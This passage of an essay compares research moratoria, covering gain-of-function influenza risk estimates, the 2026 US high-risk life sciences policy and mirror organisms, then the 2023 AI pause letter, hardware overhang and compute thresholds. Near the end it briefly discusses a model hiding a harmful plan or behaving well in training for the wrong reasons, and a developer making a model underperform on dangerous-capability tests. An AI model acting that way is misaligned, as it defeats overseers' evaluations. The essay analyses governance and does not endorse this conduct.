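Fouchier's argument that the virus had adapted to ferrets, not people, lowers the risk of the research but also its value, since the work was supposed to help health officials recognize natural viruses that might start a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby consider a case in which only a quarter of ferret-adapted viruses are dangerous to people. The risk would then be a quarter of their estimate, a level they still considered exceptionally high, and officials guided by the ferret results would focus on the wrong virus three times out of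 four. Fouchier had also once described his creation as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

The research had some practical use. CDC experts said they had sent teams to Cambodia after finding mutations there that ferret experiments had identified. Nobody could tell whether the ferret findings improved their decisions, because no one has ever recognized a pandemic influenza strain before its pandemic began. Fouchier argued that natural pandemics, which had occurred about every 30 years, were a far greater danger than laboratories. But this supports doing the experiments only if they make natural pandemics less likely or less deadly. Their benefit should also be counted only to the extent that it exceeds what the same money would achieve through safer work, such as better vaccines.

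The risk per laboratory matters more as the number of laboratories grows. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) reports that 14 laboratories were working in 2017 on bird influenza viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. The chance that at least one of these laboratories would cause a pandemic within ten years is 1.4% to 13% at Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, and practically zero at Fouchier's.

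### The Gryphon assessment

The government hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits independently, and the firm delivered its report in April 2016. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), the report estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in this research in the United States would cause a pandemic. This is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, since it covers all American laboratories together, but far higher than Fouchier's.

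Gryphon judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* therefore doubles the estimate, then multiplies it by four on the assumption that only a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. That gives a worldwide risk of 0.016% to 0.8% a year. The highest figure is 50 times the lowest, so the range is too wide to settle whether the research is worth doing.

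Gryphon estimated how much worse an outbreak would be if a virus had a particular enhancement. It was less confident about how often laboratory accidents would lead to infections, because too little was known about human error to predict this reliably. It assessed the benefits only in words, so they could not be weighed numerically against the risks. A better calculation would have needed better accident reporting, which a pause in the research would not provide by itself.

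### Review replaces the pause

In May 2016 the NSABB recommended that the research continue, with stricter review for a small part of it. The White House turned this advice into guidance in January 2017, and HHS adopted it that December as its framework for Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight, or P3CO. This ended the funding pause for HHS, including NIH. Other departments never adopted a policy of their own, so the pause remained in place for them.

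P3CO defined the class only by its outcome, with no list of viruses. It covered research reasonably expected to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", which had to be likely both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. The 2014 pause had required only one of these properties, in any mammal. A MERS virus adapted to mice would therefore usually fall outside P3CO. The White House also exempted surveillance and vaccine development outright. The NSABB had expected most surveillance and vaccine work to avoid review, but it wanted officials to review any project that would produce a pathogen with both properties.

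If a project met the definition, a panel above the funding agency considered eight criteria, including whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic, whether a safer experiment could answer the same question, and whether the possible benefits justified the risks. If the panel refused, NIH could not fund the project.

The panel had very little to do. Epstein counts four projects in about seven years:

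| Submitted | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2018 (two projects stopped by the 2014 pause) | Approved with changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits |
| 2019 | Funded only for the parts that did not involve enhanced pathogens |
| 2024 | Refused |

The officials and experts who had designed the system were surprised that so few projects were reviewed. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said that their institutions did research that might create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institution, and others may have misunderstood the definition. If neither explains the number, most of the research was escaping review. HHS disclosed little about its decisions, so outsiders could not easily tell which research had been missed. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and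 Lipsitch, 2020) called for HHS to publish its reviews before the research began.

The covid pandemic made the definition of gain-of-function research a political issue. NIH had funded research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the city where the pandemic started. It had decided that neither the 2014 pause nor P3CO covered the work, but it required the researchers to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. NIH says the viruses in the project were too different from the covid virus to have produced it. There is still no definitive evidence of whether the pandemic began in a laboratory.

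At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute responsible, denied it. Epstein attributes this disagreement to different definitions of the term. Paul meant any research that made a virus more pathogenic, while Fauci meant research that required P3CO review.

In March 2023 the NSABB recommended widening that review. The covid virus had caused a disaster despite killing only a small share of the people it infected, so the board wanted to include pathogens that were "moderately or highly" transmissible and virulent. To limit the category, it added that the pathogen must also be likely to pose a severe threat to public health, health systems or national security. It advised removing the exemptions for surveillance and vaccine research, since the purpose of making a virus does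 not change how dangerous it is. The board also asked for more openness about decisions and for equivalent oversight of American-funded work abroad. A new federal policy issued in May 2024 included most of this advice but, like the earlier policies, covered only government-funded research.

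## Mirror organisms and the 2026 US prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research

The gain-of-function rules covered changes to pathogens that laboratories already had. In December 2024, 38 scientists asked for a ban on organisms that do not exist and that they thought nobody could make for at least a decade.

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. Known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA and RNA contain right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite form of each. A mirror bacterium could reproduce, unlike the mirror proteins and pieces of mirror DNA that chemists can already make.

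Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues (2024) warned in the *Science* paper *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* that a mirror bacterium could infect people, animals and plants while escaping much of their immune defense. Immune cells recognize microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might not recognize mirror ones. They also help the body make antibodies by cutting up foreign proteins and displaying the pieces, but the enzymes that do the cutting mostly do not work on mirror proteins. Outside the body, the viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria would probably fail to kill mirror ones. A mirror bacterium would have trouble finding food because it could not digest many ordinary nutrients, but it might live on nutrients that have no handedness.

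### A ban before the thing exists

The dangers of mirror bacteria are inferred, because nobody has one to test. Adamala and colleagues recommended against research aimed at creating one, and against funding such research, unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The proposed moratorium is therefore conditional, but the condition may never be met, because the most direct test would require making the organism. Researchers can still learn something safely by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins.

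A ban this early disrupts little, because no company sells mirror bacteria and no patient depends on them. Few people had much to lose, and some of them supported the ban, including Kate Adamala, who had been working toward a mirror cell and stopped. Other laboratories also have no successful method to copy yet. Proposals to ban artificial superintelligence also concern something that does not exist yet, but companies already earn money from the systems that might lead to it.

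Deciding which steps toward a mirror cell to forbid is harder. Mirror proteins could make good drugs because enzymes do not break them down easily, so they last longer in the body. Chemists can make short ones chemically, but long ones are difficult. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, might produce them cheaply, but it would also be a main component of a mirror cell. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory has built mirror enzymes that copy DNA and RNA, has argued for protecting this molecular research, since a mirror cell is still a long way off.

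Scientists met in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September to discuss where a ban should begin. A ban that starts at the mirror ribosome would serve as a buffer, like the one Capron wanted around reproductive cloning, and would leave more time to notice somebody trying to build a mirror cell. It would also block some useful research to prevent a step that a ban on mirror cells alone would already forbid. Either ban would allow short mirror drugs, so the value of the research lost to the buffer depends mostly on how much medicine needs long mirror proteins.

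### From the 2024 policy to the 2025 suspensions

The US government included mirror organisms in a funding ban in July 2026, as part of a much wider policy on gain-of-function research. The previous policy, issued in May 2024, relied on reviewing projects in two categories. The first covered projects that used a listed pathogen or toxin and might produce a listed result, such as drug resistance, and these needed extra oversight. The second covered work expected to create a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, and was not limited to listed pathogens.

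The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, such as China, and to suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The order allowed 120 days for writing that policy, but it took 441.

NIH had to decide what to suspend in the meantime. In *New NIH "Dangerous Gain-of-Function" Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025), the University of Maine told its researchers about an NIH notice of June 18 that defined the forbidden work. COGR (2025), an association of research institutions, listed a similar reporting demand from the Department of Agriculture. According to news reports that summer, NIH had suspended dozens of projects, many of them on tuberculosis. Researchers objected that these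 were ordinary studies of a common disease. The two sides could easily disagree because laboratories often grow drug-resistant bacteria to find out how a drug works, and the order listed resistance to treatment among its outcomes.

The suspensions lasted much longer than planned under the order. When the new policy came out, NIH told grantees in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that everything flagged in 2025 would stay paused until it had written its own requirements.

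### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bears the date July 20, and officials released it on July 28. It bars federal money for research with a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes, if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences". In general terms, the outcomes are:

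1. The agent causes more harm.
2. It disrupts a protective immune response or makes a vaccine less effective.
3. It resists treatment or prevention, or becomes harder to detect.
4. It becomes more stable or spreads more easily.
5. It infects different species or different tissues.
6. People, animals or plants become more susceptible to it.
7. An eradicated or extinct agent exists again.

The three verbs cover a project's purpose, its actual result and its predicted result. The 2025 order had only the first two, so it would not have covered an experiment that was likely, but not meant, to make a virus more dangerous until the virus had become so. The phrase "substantial risk" covers such an experiment in advance, but only if experts can foresee the result. It would not have covered the modified mousepox virus of 2001 in advance if nobody expected that virus to overcome vaccination.

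The drafters describe the policy as a move from lists to risk, as does Cobb (2026) in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, written for members of a federation of scientific societies. That accurately describes the change from the older rules on dual-use research, which named particular pathogens, but P3CO already defined its class by outcome alone. The larger change since P3CO is that the policy covers more research. P3CO required two dangerous properties together, whereas one of the seven outcomes is now enough, and harm to animals or crops counts too.

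The term "biological agent" is broader still. It includes any microorganism that can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage materials, so a virus that infects only bacteria qualifies. A researcher who alters which bacteria it attacks, perhaps to treat an infection, produces the fifth outcome. Her work stays legal only because it is unlikely to have significant negative societal consequences. The policy's examples of such consequences include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm product. This second condition covers research that "could" have such consequences, but the policy sets no minimum probability.

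Adapting a human virus to mice, which caused so much trouble under the 2014 pause, shows how the two conditions work together. The adapted virus infects a new species and makes it ill, so it meets at least one of the seven descriptions. If it is no more dangerous to people, the project probably doesn't meet the second condition and can continue. But someone still has to judge whether that particular virus is more dangerous to people.

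### The line between prohibited and "potential" research

A separate track exists for "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could produce one of the outcomes but does not meet the full definition. The policy explains "potential" by what scientists with relevant expertise would expect. For research that could have serious enough consequences, this produces a scale:

| Likelihood of a listed outcome | Federal funding |
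|---|---|
| Technically possible but highly unlikely | No special restriction |
| "Non-trivial" | Only after independent review |
| A "substantial risk", or the aim of the project | Prohibited |

Suppose a team wants to study how a bacterium responds to a new antibiotic, and its experts think there is a 10% chance that a strain resistant to several drugs will emerge. That chance is surely more than trivial, but it is unclear whether it is substantial. The policy gives no number for either boundary and does not specify whether a worse outcome lowers the threshold. Reasonable reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the project is prohibited or should go to review. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq advises institutions to prepare defensible procedures for making this distinction.

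The review has several stages:

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the proposal meets either definition.
2. If it might, she and a committee of at least five experts at her institution weigh its risks and benefits before applying.
3. If an agency is considering the proposal for funding, they write a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research.
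4. A single national review body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the agency decides.

If funded work later looks as if it may meet the definition of prohibited research, the scientist must stop at once and notify her institution and the agency within 24 hours.

The national body's main task is to make sure that a project falls outside the prohibited class. It can seek changes to the experiments, but it cannot approve prohibited work because a mitigation plan would make it safer. In that respect the policy is a class-level ban. However, according to a note to the definition, the benefit of research that will help develop treatments or vaccines "should be weighed" against the possible harm. Elsewhere the policy states that it does not prohibit developing essential medical products. Neither passage makes clear whether a large enough benefit takes a project out of the class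 or only counts in its favor during review. If it takes the project out of the class, officials have to judge the project's merits before they can tell whether the ban applies, even though a class-level ban is supposed to apply regardless of merit.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by the federal health preparedness agency (ASPR), nevertheless promises "a single, clear standard" in place of complex and subjective policies. The policy does create one procedure for the whole government, which is simpler than different rules in different departments. But the standard is no less subjective, because it depends on what experts expect from experiments that nobody has done.

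The new system addresses a weakness of P3CO, which reviewed very few projects. Every applicant must now make a written statement, agencies check those statements, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative ones each year. It must also publish an annual report on its recommendations. These measures should make it harder for a project to escape review simply because nobody referred it.

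### Mirror organisms and computer-only work

The prohibition of mirror organisms is a six-word footnote to the first outcome: "This includes creation of mirror organisms." The placement is odd, because a mirror bacterium would have to be built from new components and would not be a more harmful version of an existing agent. But because the footnote includes mirror organisms explicitly, officials do not have to decide whether an organism that has never existed can cause disease.

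The policy does not define a mirror organism or mention mirror ribosomes. But it bans research that "seeks" a listed outcome, so on a natural reading it prohibits a project whose goal is a mirror cell, even if success is decades away. A chemist who makes a mirror protein as a drug can continue, because a mirror cell is not the goal. Whether work on a mirror ribosome is allowed probably depends on the scientist's purpose, which is hard to check because the same ribosome could make drugs or become part of a cell. The policy comes close to what Adamala and colleagues asked for, but it binds only federally funded research.

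Computer-only work is less restricted. Researchers may use federal money to develop biological models and even to design new forms of biological agents, as long as no foreign entity of concern takes part. If they propose to make one of the designs in a laboratory, the ordinary definitions apply. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration had warned a year earlier that AI could help malicious people synthesize pathogens. The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor the field rather than withhold funds.

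There is a practical case for prohibiting laboratory work but not computational design, since a design cannot infect anyone by accident and the same software helps to develop vaccines. But this approach does little to prevent misuse, because someone can send a finished design to another laboratory as easily as any other file. The policy's own definition of serious consequences also includes dangerous information.

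### Foreign research, private money and penalties

The policy also bans funding for a second class of research, this one abroad and defined by where the work is done and who does it instead of by its danger. Agencies may not fund any life sciences research in a country of concern, or research elsewhere outside the United States by an institution or person of concern. Even a harmless study of soil bacteria would be ineligible. Officials have 120 days to publish lists of these countries, institutions and people. Other foreign projects that could reasonably pose a threat need an assessment of the risk and of whether the institution can meet American safety standards.

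The policy has much less power over privately funded research in the United States. A university that receives federal funds for life sciences must look for dangerous gain-of-function research paid for by others and report it every year, but the policy only encourages the university to stop it. Companies and institutions without federal funds can continue such research, at some risk to their future eligibility for those funds. The drafters admit that ending the research entirely would require legislation. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. It is the first to use that term, but the 1976 NIH guidelines had already forbidden some similar experiments, including certain transfers of drug resistance.

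Scientists and institutions who violate the prohibition can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Grant agreements will also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. This wording makes it easier to bring lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly obtains money by a false statement.

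A scientist can face the five-year ban for failing to recognize and report dangerous research that she did not anticipate. If she is unsure about a project, calling it "potential" means months of review, and wrongly calling it safe could end her laboratory, so she may well choose a different project. This caution offsets some of researchers' optimism about their own work, but it also deters some research that the definition does not cover.

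### Virologists and biosafety advocates respond

Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told *Science* that she thought the government intended "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, replied that NIH has no motive to do this, since it funds the research. Even if he is right about the motive, heavy penalties and a vague boundary can discourage research without anyone intending it.

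The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) complained that the policy's wording leaves the difference between prohibited and potential research ambiguous. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to detect, prevent and treat disease (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar worries about preparedness for outbreaks.

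Wain-Hobson is delighted with the policy, including the footnote on mirror organisms. He dismisses ASM's objection partly because most of the seven outcomes appeared in the Fink report, a 2004 American study of dangerous biological research. But the Fink committee proposed its categories to identify experiments that should be reviewed before they began. A category may be suitable for review but too broad for a prohibition, so the outcomes' appearance in the report does not refute ASM's objection.

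Wain-Hobson has a stronger point about benefits. In August 2026, W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff defended gain-of-function research in the *Baltimore Sun* as essential for detecting, preventing and treating diseases that could become pandemic. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson accused them of confusing dangerous gain-of-function research with the rest, and asked for one example in which the dangerous kind had helped to develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. In Cambodia, CDC used the ferret experiments for surveillance, so that case does not answer him. His challenge is harder to apply to the 2026 definition as a whole, which also covers much work on drug resistance and on animal and plant diseases.

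NIH director Jay Bhattacharya defended the policy in the *Wall Street Journal* with a story about Enrico Fermi, who started the first nuclear chain reaction in Chicago in 1942. Bhattacharya said that Fermi went ahead only after calculating that the chance of blowing up the city was zero, and that federally funded researchers will now take the same care. Virologists have no comparable calculation, as the dispute over the risk from Fouchier's laboratory showed.

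### Waiting for the guidance

Agencies could resolve much of the ambiguity when they explain how they will apply the definitions. The policy's opening section gives them 180 days to do this, but its implementation section gives them 120. NIH is working to the shorter deadline, which falls on November 17, 2026. The government has until October 18 to set up the national review body, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to create their own committees.

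As of early October, about six weeks before the deadline, no agency appears to have published its guidance. In August, NIH (2026) released a draft biosafety policy to replace the rules descended from the 1976 recombinant DNA guidelines, but that policy is separate from the guidance. The delay most affects scientists whose work NIH paused in 2025. The suspension ends only when both the guidance and the review body are in place, so until then they have nowhere to submit even projects that would pass review.

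## The 2023 call to pause AI training and the first compute thresholds

The US government could restrict gain-of-function research because it funded much of that research. Private companies pay to train most large AI models, so a ban on government funding would hardly affect them. In March 2023 the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* instead asked the companies to pause training voluntarily. It came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

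### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had released about a week earlier, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the institute said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". People could still use existing models, and researchers could keep making them safer and easier to understand.

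The letter called for outside experts to audit the safety rules, but it did not name anyone to check that training had stopped. It also left unclear whether the pause would end after six months if the rules were unfinished. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which the Future of Life Institute published days later, acknowledged that the work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The Berg letter of 1974 set no end date, but it called for a meeting early the next year to review the halt.

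When Kahn (2023) reported on the letter for Fortune, more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By early May it had more than 27,000 signatures. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, had advised on the text. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose next models the pause would have stopped, did not sign. The moratoria on recombinant DNA and bird influenza research, by contrast, both began with signatures from people who were giving up their own experiments.

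### Applying "more powerful than GPT-4"

The letter defined the training to be paused by its outcome, a system more powerful than GPT-4. Developers learn how capable a model is by training and testing it, so each company would have had to predict a model's capability to know whether the pause applied. Comparing a planned model with GPT-4 was also difficult, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or the amount of computation used to train it. And it was unclear whether OpenAI could keep training GPT-4 itself, since any improvement would make it more powerful than the existing version.

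When people asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the Future of Life Institute answered that training compute was a good proxy for a model's power and that a pause could apply above some threshold, but it did not give a number. The campaign group PauseAI counts a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has more than 10^12 parameters, if its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, or if its capabilities are expected to exceed GPT-4's.

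These tests can classify the same model differently. DeepSeek-V3 is below both numerical thresholds, yet DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of GPT-4o, an improved successor to GPT-4. Only the test of expected capability would have covered DeepSeek-V3, so a developer would still have had to predict the model's capability, which the thresholds were meant to make unnecessary.

### Yudkowsky's demand for an indefinite halt

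Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had warned about advanced AI for two decades, refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. Writing in TIME on March 29, 2023, he called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted governments to limit the computation anyone could use to train a model and lower the limit as algorithms improved. He also wanted them to shut down the large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and be willing to destroy an unauthorized data center by airstrike.

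Yudkowsky expected that an AI much smarter than humans, built with anything like current methods, would kill everyone. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but he thought nobody would survive this one. AI research had taken more than 60 years to reach GPT-4, and he believed making superhuman AI safe could easily take half that long. He considered a six-month pause better than nothing, but far too short.

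Some readers thought he had called for nuclear strikes on countries that refused to join. He replied that he meant conventional strikes on data centers, which governments should carry out even if the other country threatened nuclear retaliation. He acknowledged that most treaties bind only the states that sign them, and cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor as a precedent. He did not expect governments to adopt his plan. The plan is hard to defend without being nearly as certain of catastrophe as he was, because if a data center is unlikely to cause one, attacking it and risking nuclear war may be more dangerous than leaving it alone.

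### The response

No major laboratory paused. Six months after the letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that work was "still charging ahead". On the letter's first anniversary, its organizer, Aguirre, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Musk told a Paris conference in June 2023 that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but wanted to put his opinion on record (Fortune, 2023). The next month he announced his own AI company, xAI.

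The Future of Life Institute believed that the AI companies would have liked to pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a joint public commitment would relieve that pressure. This is the usual argument for a voluntary moratorium. But none of the leading companies had agreed to pause before the letter came out, so the first to stop would still have stopped alone.

The letter may have had more influence on public debate. Axios credited it with making deep fears about AI more normal to express, and noted that the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from companies in the following months. The letter's influence is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which had come out four months earlier. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter's authors were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed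 to persuade.

### Would a pause end in a jump?

Some people who took the dangers of AI seriously thought a pause would make them worse. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued this in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), partly because of hardware overhang, the unused potential that builds up if chips keep improving while training is paused. Developers could use all of that improvement at once when the pause ended, so models might become much more capable within a short time, leaving researchers little chance to study the steps in between.

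How much potential builds up depends on the length of the pause. Belrose assumed that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, so after t years it has grown by a factor of

2^(t / 2.5)

This is 16 after ten years and 256 after twenty, but only about 1.15 after six months. Companies were also spending more each year, and Heim and Koessler put total growth in the compute of large training runs at about fourfold a year, or a doubling every six months. So the overhang argument is weak against the pause the letter requested, but much stronger against a halt that lasts for decades and then ends suddenly.

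*Against argument from overhang risk*, an essay written in August 2023, disputes the assumption that everything else would continue as before during a pause. It argues that investors would put less money into chips, data centers and research, and that fewer people would enter the field. Some of the missing work has to happen in sequence, so developers could not do it all at once afterward. One reader replied that chips alone would improve 64-fold in three years, and that better algorithms and larger budgets would raise the total to 32,000-fold. At Belrose's rate, chips would improve only 2.3-fold in that time, so the size of the predicted jump depends mainly on the assumed growth rate.

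History offers little support for the overhang argument. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for an outside interruption followed by rapid catching up. The closest match was the land speed record. It hardly moved between 1939 and 1963 because war diverted industry, but in the same period engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Drivers then put jet engines in cars and raised the record rapidly for two years, though not quite to the earlier trend. This is weak evidence about AI, since few technologies have been completely banned and later allowed again.

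AI Impacts suggests that overhang is rare partly because governments seldom lift bans completely. That makes a sudden jump less likely, but it also means that a pause intended to be temporary might never be fully lifted. Another suggested reason is that a ban reduces demand for the technology's inputs, in this case AI chips. But companies could keep selling access to existing models during a pause on training, and running those models also takes chips, so demand might not fall much.

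### Less careful developers

Belrose doubted that every important country would join a pause, because any country that stayed out could expect large economic and military rewards. If only some countries paused, the researchers least concerned about safety would go to work for laboratories in the others, perhaps remotely, and illegal laboratories in the countries that paused would rent foreign chips.

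The Future of Life Institute replied that the pause would affect only a few very large developers and that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. This was a reasonable defense of a six-month pause, but the organization also expected the safety work to take longer. Pausing long enough to finish that work would have put the lead at risk unless other countries also paused.

Aguirre told Axios that China already required approval for products such as chatbots, which he took as proof that governments can slow the release of AI when they want to. But a government willing to delay a chatbot's release might not be willing to stop the training of more powerful models, including ones it might want for its military.

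Belrose also opposed a pause that included everyone, because she thought a world authority strong enough to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny. This danger grows with the number of computers inspectors have to monitor. As long as a leading training run needs tens of thousands of specialized chips, inspectors can concentrate on a limited number of data centers. As chips and algorithms improve, they would have to monitor more and more ordinary computers, so this objection also grows stronger the longer a ban lasts.

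### Does safety research need new models?

A pause would have confined safety researchers to models no more powerful than GPT-4. Belrose argued that they make progress by repeatedly testing and correcting models, and that they need powerful models to do this. She pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose model to study and produced theories that, in her view, did little good and sometimes misled the field. But a pause in 2023 would have left researchers with GPT-4, a far better model to study than any they had in 2019, and with many unanswered questions about it.

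The reply that safety work needs time is strongest if people could not recover from the first serious failure. Yudkowsky thought they could not, so he wanted researchers to solve the problem before anyone built the dangerous system. Mirror bacteria pose a similar difficulty, because the most direct test of their danger requires making them. With AI, however, researchers can study weaker models first, and the dispute is over how much this can tell them about stronger ones.

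The two also disagreed about how hard the problem is. Belrose was optimistic because developers can read and change every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain. Training calculates how each of these numbers should change to improve the measured result. She argued that this would tend to remove a secret harmful plan, because the plan would add complexity without improving the result. Yudkowsky called the same numbers "inscrutable", since people can read them without knowing what they mean. Training also corrects only what is measured, and if a model behaves well during training for the wrong reasons, the measured result will not differ. In that case, Belrose's argument depends on training favoring the simpler, honest solution.

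People who expect researchers to learn how to make AI safe by working with gradually stronger models see a pause as lost practice. Others think a pause would give researchers more time, because they expect those models to become dangerous before anyone understands them. This disagreement remained unresolved after the 2023 debate.

### Compute enters the law

Governments did not impose the moratorium the letter had requested as a fallback, but several lawmakers adopted the compute threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, set it at 10^26 operations. A company training or planning to train a model above that threshold had to notify the government, explain how it protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model misbehave. No publicly known model had used that much compute at the time. President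 Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, uses a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Besides testing and reporting, the developer of a model above the threshold has to reduce the risks it finds and secure the model against cyberattacks. The law presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk". The developer can try to rebut that presumption, and the European Commission can place a model below the threshold in the same category. As Al Ramiah and colleagues point out, the Commission can also change the threshold without a new act of Parliament. This avoids some of the trouble with definitions fixed in statutes.

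California's legislature passed a third version, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, the developer would have had to write a safety plan and build in a way to shut the model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected partly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but mainly requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents.

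The cost condition in SB 1047 would have raised the bill's effective compute threshold as computation became cheaper, whereas Yudkowsky wanted the ceiling to fall over time. Heim and Koessler estimated, using a low rental price for chips, that the computation for a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million. At that price, a run would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million, and at lower prices it would have needed more.

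None of these thresholds forbade training. A company could exceed any of them tenfold if it carried out the resulting duties. SB 1047 came closest to a prohibition because it would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable harm. But that rule depended on the risk from the particular model, so it was a form of project-level review, and compute only determined which models needed it.

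A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. This growth means more work for companies and officials when a threshold triggers only reporting, but a threshold that forbade training would stop a growing number of projects, many of them no longer near the frontier.

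### How well does compute track danger?

Heim and Koessler connect compute to danger in three steps. More training compute usually reduces a model's errors in predicting text, a relationship researchers call a scaling law. A model with fewer prediction errors is usually more capable. A more capable model can usually do more harm, because people can misuse it for more things and will trust it with more important tasks.

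Each step is imperfect, and the imperfections accumulate. Suppose that each of the three correlations is 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match, and that each step depends only on the one before. The correlation between compute and danger is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

and compute explains only about a quarter of the differences in danger between models (0.51² ≈ 0.26). The 0.8 is invented, but it shows how three fairly strong relationships can add up to what Heim and Koessler call a "very crude proxy". The last step is probably the weakest, because the danger also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

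They still prefer compute to the alternatives as a first filter. A company could deliberately make a model do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, but with a given training method it cannot use much less compute without getting a less capable model. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. They add that a cruder measure should trigger cheaper and less final requirements, which counts against using compute for a ban.

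Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, objected in 2024 even to using compute as a filter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted". Heim and Koessler replied that she had misjudged the thresholds' purpose, because the American and European rules used them mostly to decide which models to examine more closely. They agreed that compute might become a worse proxy for risk, but expected this to happen gradually.

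It happened faster than that suggests. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, about four months after their paper. Developers train such models to work through a problem at length before answering, often by rewarding correct answers to mathematics or programming questions. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by giving the base version of V3 more training of this kind. According to DeepSeek, R1 solved about 80% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 39% for V3. The additional training took only about 5% as many chip-hours as training V3 had. The European Commission includes post-training in a model's total, but even with it R1 would have reached only roughly a third of the European threshold.

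Heavy use of inference is harder still to capture, because it adds nothing to the training total. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 10% of its attempts, and the user can check whether an answer works. With 30 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^30 ≈ 0.96, or 96%.

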